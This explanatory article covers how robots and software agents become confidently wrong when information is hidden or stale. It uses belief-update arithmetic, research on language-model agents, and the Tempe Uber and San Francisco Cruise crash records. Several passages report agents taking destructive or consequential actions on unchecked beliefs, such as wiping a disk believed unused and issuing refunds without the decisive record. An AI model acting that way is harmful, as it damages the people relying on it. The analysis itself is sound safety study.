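# Confident errors by robots and software agents when information is hidden or out of date

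## How an agent becomes sure of something that is no longer true

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, and programs that use a language model to edit files, query databases or issue refunds. Every agent acts on an internal picture of the world. This picture is always a little wrong, because sensors have limited range and the world keeps changing. The errors are mostly harmless, but they become dangerous when the agent can no longer observe something important, or relies on an old reading of it, and keeps acting as if its picture were accurate.

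In one invented case, a car is approaching a parked van. Its camera has followed a pedestrian for two seconds when she walks behind the van. After a few frames without her, the software deletes her from its list of nearby objects and plans for an empty road, although she is still walking towards the gap in front of the van.

In the other case, a software agent is freeing up storage for a company. At 9:00 it reads a settings file, which lists disk A as the destination for nightly backups. At 9:10 an engineer changes the destination to disk B. At 9:30 the agent, still relying on what it read at 9:00, wipes disk B because it believes the disk is unused.

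In both cases, the agent had an accurate reading of a fact and then lost access to it, and the software treated the lack of new information as evidence. It concluded that there was no pedestrian because none was in the frame, and that there had been no edit because it had not seen one.

An observation is the information that reaches the agent at a given moment, such as a camera frame or the text that a database returns. The agent's world model is what it currently takes to be true of its surroundings. A program may store it explicitly, as a list of objects and positions, or it may be implicit in a neural network. Occlusion occurs when another object or the agent's own body blocks a sensor's view of an object, as when a robot's arm passes in front of its camera. Transient context is information that holds only for a time, such as the contents of the settings file or a lane closure. A stale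 observation is a reading the agent still relies on although a fresh reading would differ. Staleness depends on whether the thing observed has changed, so a reading of a file can be stale after two seconds or still good after a week.

Confidence is the probability an agent assigns to what it believes. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right, so a well-calibrated agent that is 90% confident in each of a hundred statements is right about ninety times. An agent that acts without checking behaves as though its confidence were close to 100%, even if it might report a lower figure when asked. Any agent with limited sensors will make mistakes, but a car that assigned a 30% chance to a pedestrian being hidden from view would have a reason to slow down.

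### Acting without seeing the state

The partially observable Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of this situation. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) set out the general framework in control theory. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought later work on it from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its running example is a robot in an office building whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes register a T-junction as an L-junction.

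The model has a set of states, each a complete description of everything relevant in the world, and a set of actions. The transition probability T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The agent never sees the state, but receives an observation o. The observation probability O(o | s′, a) is the chance of receiving o when action a has led to state s′. A reward for each state and action defines what the agent should try to achieve.

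*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the same model to language-model agents, where the state includes the contents of databases and the user's preferences, and the observations are tool outputs and the user's messages. In the workplace example of *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), the state is a company's entire digital workspace, perhaps millions of files along with service settings and system logs. No agent could see all of that at once, and access rules would forbid much of it anyway.

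Since the agent cannot know the state, it needs a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. Kaelbling and colleagues considered keeping only the most probable state but rejected this as insufficient in general, because a lost agent should act differently from one that is not lost, for example by stopping to read a sign. With the full set of probabilities, the agent also doesn't need to store its history, because a correctly computed belief state already contains all the information in that history about the current state.

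After each action and observation the agent replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum is the prediction step, which moves the old probabilities forward according to how the world tends to change. The factor O then weights each predicted state by how well it accounts for what the agent has just observed. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. The arithmetic guarantees good calibration only if the transition and observation probabilities are correct, a condition that Kaelbling and colleagues state.

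### The van in numbers

Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.9 to a pedestrian being behind the van. Its detector finds a visible pedestrian 95% of the time and never fires when nobody is there. For simplicity, nobody moves.

A filter (the program that carries out the belief update) might ignore the van. It then assumes that a pedestrian who is present has only a 5% chance of going undetected, while an empty space always produces a miss. After one miss its belief that she is there is

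$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 1} = \frac{0.045}{0.145} \approx 0.31$$

A second miss lowers the probability that she is there to 0.02. At ten frames a second, the car takes a fifth of a second to go from nearly sure that she is there to nearly sure that she is not.

A second filter has the same camera, detector and starting belief, but its observation model accounts for the van blocking the view. The probability of no detection behind the van is one whether or not anyone is there, so the belief stays at 0.9 however many frames arrive.

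| Misses in a row | Ignores the van, 95% detector | Ignores the van, 99% detector | Knows the view is blocked | Gives blockage an even chance, 95% detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The last column covers a car that cannot tell whether the van blocks its view. Its belief that a pedestrian is there dips a little and then settles, because a pedestrian who keeps going undetected is almost certainly behind the van. This works only if the filter treats the blockage as a lasting condition. If it treats the blockage as a new coin toss in every frame, ten misses lower the belief to about 0.01, and the car ends up almost as wrong as if it had never considered the van.

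Researchers on tracking call a missed detection "negative information". *Split Happens!* (2022) treats it as evidence that the object is outside the sensor's field of view, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the object does not exist. The sensor model in *Active Object Tracking using Context Estimation* (2019) gives "nothing detected" one probability when the target is inside the camera's cone of view and another when it is outside. Many practical filters instead use one constant detection probability. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025) makes the probability depend on which other objects might block the view. On one street video, its filter produced about 2,007 correct estimates of occluded pedestrians, against 1,007 for the same filter without the change. False positives rose from 493 to 914 because the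 filter also keeps tracking some people who have gone.

The search for Air France flight 447 used the same calculation. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, and two ships searched for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders without detecting them. A year later, French investigators asked a team of analysts to map the probable location of the wreck. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team accounted for the failure to detect the beacons. Earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving impact. Allowing for this, the team put the chance of detection at 0.77 within 1,730 metres of a ship's path, and so multiplied the probability of every position in that zone by 0.23 before rescaling.

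Searchers found the wreck inside the zone in 2011, after a week of undersea search. The one beacon that investigators recovered and tested gave no signal even on a full battery. Because Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons, they had also drawn a map that assumed both were dead, and the wreck's true position falls in a high-probability area on that map. They later wrote that they should have computed beacon failure and wreck position jointly, which is the method used for the last column of the table. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that searchers who had ruled out the area as already covered would never have found the aircraft.

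Software agents face the same choice whenever a search finds nothing. Database designers distinguish a closed-world assumption, under which a missing fact counts as false, from an open-world assumption, under which it stays unknown. Which one is right depends on how much the record covers. If a phrase is missing from a conference's full index of titles, no paper there has it in its title, but if it is only missing from the top twenty search results, one still might. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 pairs of questions that differ only in whether the record covers the question. With plain prompting, three smaller language models answered "no" from records that did not cover the question in 37%, 41% and 76% of cases. The researchers then tested the model with the 37% rate using a prompt that stated the rule explicitly. Adding an instruction to prefer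 "unknown" when in doubt cut its unjustified "no" answers from 27% to 13%, but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. When a search covers everything relevant, finding nothing is evidence of absence, and an agent that discounts every failed search loses that information.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a method for specifying business agents in which the software labels each piece of required evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. A timeout at a facility database then cannot reach the agent as "zero capacity".

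### Four faults

A confident wrong belief can enter at four different points, and what repairs one of them may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the agent could never have observed the fact. A child who was standing behind the van before the car turned into the street appears in no frame, so the car can allow for her only through its starting belief. Robot arms have a similar problem. Many now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026), these models implicitly assume that the object named in the instruction is in the current camera view. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blocked the camera's view with other objects and found that leading models performed substantially worse.

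Software agents also act on facts they haven't established. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) took 43 tasks, each calling for one consequential action, such as a refund, and made one decisive record unavailable. Three agent set-ups still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had called the tool affected by the missing record at some point, so most had at least looked for the record. Adding a warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference.

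The pedestrian behind the van illustrates a different fault. The car observed her, so the old belief b in the formula held the right information, but the car then lost it. Language-model agents lose information too, for instance when an instruction given early in a long task stops affecting what they do. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Planning and memory failures, including forgotten constraints, came to dominate as tasks grew longer.

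The agent kept its reading of the settings file after the reading had gone out of date. It skipped the prediction step, the sum over T, which should lower confidence as time passes even when no new observation arrives. If colleagues have a 1% chance of changing the file in any given minute, the agent should be about 74% sure of its nine o'clock reading by half past nine and 55% sure by ten, but it acted as though it were still 100% sure. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps writing database queries for an old layout after someone has renamed the columns; some of those queries fail, and others silently return wrong results. The way agents store information encourages this error. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for recording conclusions from uncertain observations as settled facts, with no confidence figure that could be lowered over time.

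The remaining fault is that the agent assumes its own action worked. For example, a shell command fails for lack of permission, and the agent issues further commands that depend on it. In the belief update, this means the transition probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot moves along a row of four cells. The third is a recognisable goal, the other three look identical, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of those three. It moves east twice without seeing the goal. If each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the wrong way, the probability that the robot is now in the last cell is 0.736. A robot that assumes its moves always succeed would set that probability to 1 and be wrong about one time in four.

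An agent can keep such an assumption even after it receives evidence against it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examines 100 cases from a text-based household simulation in which a language-model agent had ignored what it had just observed. The researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three moments and compared its scores for the two answers. Before the action, the scores were nearly equal. Straight after the action, before any result had come back, the wrong answer scored much higher. The contrary observation then narrowed the gap only slightly, and the wrong answer still scored higher. Adding a correct description of the situation to the text reversed the model's belief, and the agents completed more of the tasks. The researchers chose these cases because the agent had failed in this way, so the experiment explains how the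 failure works but doesn't measure how common it is.

Faults can also combine. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a study of robot planning in manufacturing, tested vision-language models that received only the current image and kept no memory. When an object slipped from the gripper in transit, the image showed an empty gripper. Without a record that the robot had been holding something, the model could not determine whether the object had been placed, dropped or never picked up. The models consistently treated the slip as a successful placement and went on to the next step.

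### Why a more accurate sensor does not cure them

A more accurate detector makes the error worse for the filter that ignores the van. With a 95% detector, the probability it assigns to the pedestrian being there falls to 0.31 after one miss. With a 99% detector, it falls to 0.08 after one miss and to less than 0.001 after two. The update gives more weight to a miss from a more reliable detector, which is correct when the view is clear but dangerous when a van blocks it, because the 99% applies only to pedestrians the camera can see.

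More accurate perception would help even less with the other faults. The storage agent read its file correctly at nine o'clock. The car's camera detected the pedestrian before the software deleted the detection. In the household simulation, the agent received the observation as a correct sentence of text, with no perception involved, and still acted on its earlier expectation.

A more accurate detector does help once the observation probabilities are right. For the car that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a blocked view, a single miss from the 95% detector raises that probability to 0.87, and a miss from the 99% detector raises it to 0.90. But neither detector can detect a pedestrian hidden behind the van. That requires a view from another position, so even a mediocre camera across the street would reveal more about the pedestrian than a perfect one on the car.

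## Tracing the wrong belief in two driverless-car crashes

After an accident, investigators usually know what the machine did and have to work out what it took to be true at the time. Driverless cars are useful for studying this because they log what their sensors detect, how the software labels each object and where it predicts the object will go. Two crashes left unusually full public records. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman whom its sensors had detected 5.6 seconds earlier. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped with her underneath it, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet.

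### How to read an incident record

Put everything on one clock, with zero at the moment of harm, and fill in three columns:

- what was true, taken as far as possible from evidence that the machine did not interpret, such as raw video or measurements at the site;
- what the sensors registered, such as radar echoes, camera frames or the jolt of an impact;
- what the system took to be true, meaning the objects it listed, their labels and speeds, and the paths it predicted for them.

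If the log doesn't record what the system believed, investigators can infer it from the system's plans. For example, a car that plans to drive straight through a spot is treating that spot as empty.

The analyst then finds the earliest row in which the sensors registered something that the system's picture omits or contradicts. If the sensors never registered the relevant fact, the cause is occlusion or a weak sensor, and the remedy is a better view or more caution. If they registered it and the software then lost it, a better sensor will not help. Next, the analyst identifies the action that depended on the wrong belief and the last moment at which a correct belief would have changed the outcome. The final step is to change only one thing in the record and ask whether the harm would still have happened. The method also works for software agents, with tool outputs in place of sensor readings.

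### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table rearranges the report's timeline. Most rows mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

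| Seconds before impact | What was true | What the sensors registered | What the system took to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | She is walking across the turn lanes | Radar: an object, with an estimated speed | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Walking | Lidar: an object | An unknown object, new and standing still |
| 4.2 | Walking | Lidar: an object | A vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | Entering the left through lane | Lidar: an object | A vehicle driving along the left lane |
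| 3.8 to 2.7 | Walking | Lidar: an object | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still after each change |
| 2.6 | Walking | Lidar: an object | A bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | Walking | Lidar: an object | A bicycle riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Partly in the car's lane | Lidar: an object | An unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | In the car's path | Lidar: an object | A bicycle in the car's own lane, and an emergency |

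Investigators found a clear line of sight from the driver's seat to the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds, and streetlights lit the part of the road she was crossing. The sensors registered an object in every row of the table, but the system discarded its own record of the object's earlier positions.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, explains how the software predicted an object's path. It combined a goal with a tracking history, which was a list of the object's earlier positions. The goal depended on the object's label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally expected to travel along that lane, while an object labelled "other" had no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. It then had no earlier position to compare with the current one, so it usually predicted that the object would stay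 where it was.

A single reading of the woman's position could not show that she was crossing the road. That took a series of readings, which the software discarded each time it reclassified her. As a result, 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to pass to the right of what it treated as a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. Three tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

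The system's label for her was wrong from the start, but its belief about her movement mattered most. That belief stopped matching the sensor readings at 5.2 seconds, when the system listed a new object whose speed it could not determine, even though the radar had estimated a speed 0.4 seconds earlier.

The software also predicted her path wrongly at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, even though the label had lasted long enough for it to use some history. It expected a vehicle, and later a bicycle, to travel along the left lane, because that was the goal attached to those labels. It could predict a mid-block crossing only for someone it detected continuously as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. In terms of the belief update, it gave almost no probability to the transition that was taking place.

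The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or changing the braking force faster than a set limit. During the delay, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, although the software didn't alert her. Uber had added the delay because it expected false alarms and didn't want them to make the car brake violently.

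When the second ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case the design ruled out hard braking, even to reduce the force of the impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

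The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. It reasoned that errors are normal in an experimental system, so the company should have had other safeguards ready for them.

### Which change would have been enough in Tempe

Removing the suppression would have achieved little on its own. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. If it had braked at once within its own limits, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because one of those limits restricted how quickly braking could build up, and the build-up would have taken most of the remaining time. Uber later raised that limit fourfold. With the higher limit, the car would have reached the same point at about 22 mph, roughly a quarter of a second later. These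 rough figures ignore any delay in the brakes.

By the same arithmetic, the car could have stopped within its original limits if it had begun braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds, the software had kept the label "bicycle" steadily enough to use some history. If it had predicted then that the bicycle would cross the road, the car would have had just enough time to stop.

It is less clear whether keeping the tracking history alone would have produced that prediction. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This version kept an object's history when its label changed, but it also allowed for people crossing mid-block and included other changes, so the replay cannot show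 the effect of any one change.

There is better evidence that keeping the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking on would have helped, a change unrelated to the software's memory. Uber disabled that braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so fractions of a second mattered. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, in which the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

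An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped in time if she had applied maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. The end of that 1.9-second window was about two seconds before impact.

Uber changed most of these things at once. Its software now used all of an object's earlier positions, regardless of how the object was labeled, and treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal. Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and left Volvo's system switched on. It also put a second employee back in each car and cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it had tested only at the lower speeds.

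### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside set off from a traffic light alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

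Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis and a law firm's report on the company's dealings with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two documents' timelines and drew safety-engineering lessons that were outside the scope of both. The table draws on Exponent and Koopman.

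| Seconds from impact | What was true | What the sensors registered | What the system took to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | A person | A pedestrian, clear of the car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Camera: the collision | A pedestrian who will not enter the car's lane |
| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her forward | Intermittent detections | Pedestrian track dropped |
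| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Intermittent detections | Nothing that calls for braking |
| −0.3 | She is lying ahead of the car | Intermittent detections | A pedestrian, for the last time |
| −0.25 | She is lying ahead of the car | Something occupying the road | Occupied space; the car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | An impact; lidar: only her raised leg | A collision with the side of the car |
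| +1.83 | She is under the car, which has just stopped | Left camera: her feet and lower legs | A side collision, with the car still short of the outermost lane; it pulls away |
| +5.8 | The car is dragging her | Left camera: her legs; wheel speeds that disagree | A fault in the car; it begins to stop |

The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and its picture of the scene was accurate until the Nissan hit her. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the planning software did not account for that possibility because it checked each path only for conflict with the car's own.

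Two seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, its beliefs stopped matching its sensor readings. According to Koopman, the software lost track of her at that point, 0.9 seconds after the Nissan struck her, though it still detected her intermittently. The car behaved as if it had forgotten that anyone was nearby, which Koopman calls the "vanishing pedestrian." When it did brake, it was reacting to an unidentified object in the road ahead rather than to a person it was tracking.

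Unlike the woman in Tempe, she became partly hidden as the car reached her. The car's own body blocked the view of the lidars that supply its collision-detection system, so they detected only one leg, raised and bent towards the next lane. That system determines which part of the car was hit by looking up where nearby objects were just before the impact. It found the wrong position for her, so it recorded a side collision when she was in front of the car.

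Because of that mistake, the car responded in the wrong way. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision of this kind, but it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. Pulling out of traffic is usually safer than blocking a lane, but not when a person is under the car. The maneuver was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that a driverless car enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that reduces it as far as possible.

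The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again at 1.83 seconds. Remote operators in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving.

The wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not label or track them. The car reached 7.7 mph before her body made one of its wheels turn at a different speed from the others. According to the engineer Luu, whose notes summarise the law firm's report, the car's systems flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car therefore stopped dragging her because of a second false belief, although its programming allowed it to travel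 up to 100 feet.

The wrong position caused the dragging, not the loss of the label "pedestrian". Exponent ruled out the intermittent labelling as a factor in what the car did after the collision, because Cruise's software then treats everything that is not a vehicle as a person. Uber's repair, keeping an object's history when its label changed, might therefore not have helped the Cruise car.

According to Koopman, the law firm's report quotes Cruise staff calling the idea that the car should have kept track of her "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Their case is fairly strong for the three seconds before the impact, when she was tumbling over the roof of another car. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her, since drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

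The argument is much weaker for what happened after the car stopped. Even without tracking her through the air, the car needed only to keep a record that a person had been a few feet away seconds earlier and that her current position was unknown. Like the filter that allowed for the parked van, it could then have maintained the belief that someone was hidden nearby, which would have been grounds to stay where it was. Exponent's own comparison with a human driver supports this, since an alert driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating.

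### Which change would have kept the Cruise car still

Earlier braking might have prevented the car from hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car needed to send a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her, but it sent the command only 0.25 seconds before. She landed in the car's lane right at the 0.78-second deadline, so if the car had waited until then to respond, it would have had no time to react. If it had responded when the Nissan hit her, it would have had 2.1 seconds. Exponent nevertheless concluded that contact "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had responded to the Nissan's collision. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline, and the redactions make its reasoning difficult to check.

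Koopman looks further back, to when the Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane. It sped up because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that speeding up conflicts with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. At a lower speed, the car would have needed less distance to stop.

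Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the dragging. If the software had recorded a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. If the map had been right, the car would already have met the location requirement for pulling over. Correcting the map is the weaker fix, because the same misjudged collision in an inner lane would still have set the car moving.

A rule that the car must stay still until a human has looked, whenever it hits what might be a person, would have worked even with the position and the map both wrong. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. A few seconds would have let the remote operators connect before the car moved, and one of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Such a rule would also leave more cars stopped in traffic. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for vehicles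 that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the decision to pull over automatically.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, that a car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". It said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise later announced that it had updated the software to address "the underlying issues", but did not describe the change. It had also paused all its driving operations and created the post of chief safety officer. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told the state's regulator about the dragging when they met the day after the crash.

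The evidence from San Francisco is weaker than the evidence from Tempe. In Tempe, a government agency examined the sensor playback and built the timeline itself, so the sequence of labels is well established, although Uber supplied the data. Exponent, which analysed the San Francisco crash, worked for Cruise, relied on its data and documents, and had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Koopman advises readers to assume that both published reports present the most favourable picture possible. The times of the impact, the stop and the restart are fairly reliable because they come from the car's recorded motion. The explanation of why the software moved the car depends on Exponent's interpretation of a system that outsiders cannot inspect.

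Three minutes after the crash, the car transmitted a 14-second clip that included the impact but ended before the dragging. Cruise's communications team drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, an account that the first recordings to reach staff would have supported. According to Luu, the first known message inside the company about the car's later movement came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash, from an engineer who had gone through the data from the remote-assistance centre.

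## Keeping track of objects that pass out of view

The Cruise car lost its track of the pedestrian less than a second after the Nissan struck her. A track is a perception system's running record of where one object has been, how fast it moves and what it is. Trackers, the programs that maintain these records, have to delete them at some point, because most objects that disappear for good have left the area. Deciding when to delete a track is hard when a person has only walked behind something.

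### From first detection to deletion

Most trackers rely on a separate detector, which draws a box around every object it finds in each frame. The tracker then works out which boxes show the same object. SORT, the tracker introduced in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016), set the pattern, and Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, still use it as the starting point for their survey. A track goes through these steps:

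1. A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, which stays tentative for a few frames in case the detection was a false alarm.
2. Before each new frame, the tracker predicts where every object should be, usually by assuming that it has kept its speed and direction.
3. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the new detections, typically by how much they overlap, and chooses the best overall set of pairs.
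4. A track with a match takes on the new position, which also corrects its estimated speed.
5. A track without a match continues on its prediction alone, while a counter records the frames since its last match.
6. When the counter passes a maximum age, the tracker deletes the track.

DeepSORT, the successor to SORT described in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), treats an object as having left the scene once it has gone undetected for more than a set number of frames, even if something was blocking the view. *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) calls such counting the most prevalent method and describes an alternative in which even a low-confidence detection keeps a track alive. This helps only while a person is still partly visible.

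SORT deletes lost tracks early because constant speed is a poor model of how people really move and because a short list of tracks saves computing time. Its designers accepted that an object that reappeared would get a new identity.

### How far a hidden pedestrian could have moved

Step 2 usually runs on a Kalman filter, a version of the belief update for bell-shaped uncertainty. It stores a best estimate of position and speed, along with how far off each might be. While an object is hidden, the filter can only predict, so its uncertainty grows. Along one direction, the variance of the position (the square of its standard deviation) after t seconds is

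$$\sigma^2(t) = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_v^2 t^2 + \frac{q t^3}{3}$$

Here σx is the error in position when the object disappeared, and σv is the error in speed at that moment. The speed error adds a position error that grows in proportion to time. The last term covers unpredictable changes of speed, and q sets their strength. A small change of speed at time s shifts the object for the remaining t − s seconds, so its contribution to the variance is proportional to (t − s)². Adding these contributions from 0 to t gives qt³/3. *Attention-Bayesian Hybrid Approach to Modular Multiple Particle Tracking* (2025) derives the same cubic growth from random acceleration, and *Unobservable Systems* (2025) lists the term in its standard "nearly constant velocity" model. The formula assumes that the starting errors in position and speed are unrelated.

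In this example, the parked van hides 3.5 metres of the pedestrian's path, which she walks in 2.5 seconds at 1.4 metres a second. The other assumed values are σx = 0.2 m, σv = 0.3 m/s and q = 0.5 m²/s³.

| Seconds hidden | Variance from starting position (m²) | From starting speed (m²) | From later changes of speed (m²) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
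| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 2.60 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.25 | 20.83 | 4.81 |

After 2.5 seconds, about four fifths of the variance comes from what she may have done since she disappeared. Eliminating the starting error with a perfect sensor would only have reduced the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.6 metres.

The q used here is probably higher than a typical walker requires. In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid stretches of recorded traffic from a forecasting program and measured how far its predictions drifted. Their fitted formula implies that, 2.5 seconds after a pedestrian walking steadily at 1.4 metres a second was last seen, nine predictions in ten would be within about 1.2 metres of the true position. With the Kalman figures above, covering the same share would take 2.9 metres on either side. But with a smaller q, the predicted range would be more likely to miss a pedestrian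 who stops behind the van or starts to run.

Suppose the tracker deletes her after one second. The standard deviation is then only 0.54 metres, so the tracker discards a position that is probably right to within about a metre. The car plans for an empty road for the next 1.5 seconds. When she steps out, the software starts a new track for her. The track stays tentative for three frames, which take 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second, and a car at 30 mph covers four metres in that time. Some trackers, including the one in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), also give every new track a speed of zero, so a walking woman is at first tracked as stationary, much as happened in Tempe.

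A tracker can keep the track and still fail to recognise her. If the predicted position is 1.8 metres off, a box the width of a person won't overlap with the prediction, so a tracker that matches by overlap will start a new track anyway. The matching rule has to allow larger gaps as the uncertainty grows.

### Forgetting a person or braking for nobody

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, showed how often early deletion breaks a track. They tested an existing tracker on the validation set of the Waymo Open Dataset, a set of 20-second driving recordings at ten frames a second. The tracker switched a vehicle's identity 2,891 times, and early deletion caused all but one of those switches. Their own tracker, which never deletes a track and predicts with an ordinary Kalman filter, made 114 switches. In a separate test, keeping lost tracks for five seconds instead of 0.2 seconds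 cut the mismatch rate by a factor of 20.

Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar change. When they extended the limit from about one second to two on three sets of videos of people, a combined score for detection and identity, out of 100, changed by less than 0.2 points on each set. This is probably partly because one second already covers most gaps in those videos. Wang and colleagues also predicted positions in three-dimensional space, where constant speed is a better approximation than in a flat image.

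Neither experiment measured the errors caused by remembering people who have gone. The immortal tracker outputs only the tracks that match a detection in the current frame. Its predictions for unmatched tracks therefore never count as false positives, but they also never reach a planner. A car that used this output would still plan as if the road behind the van were empty.

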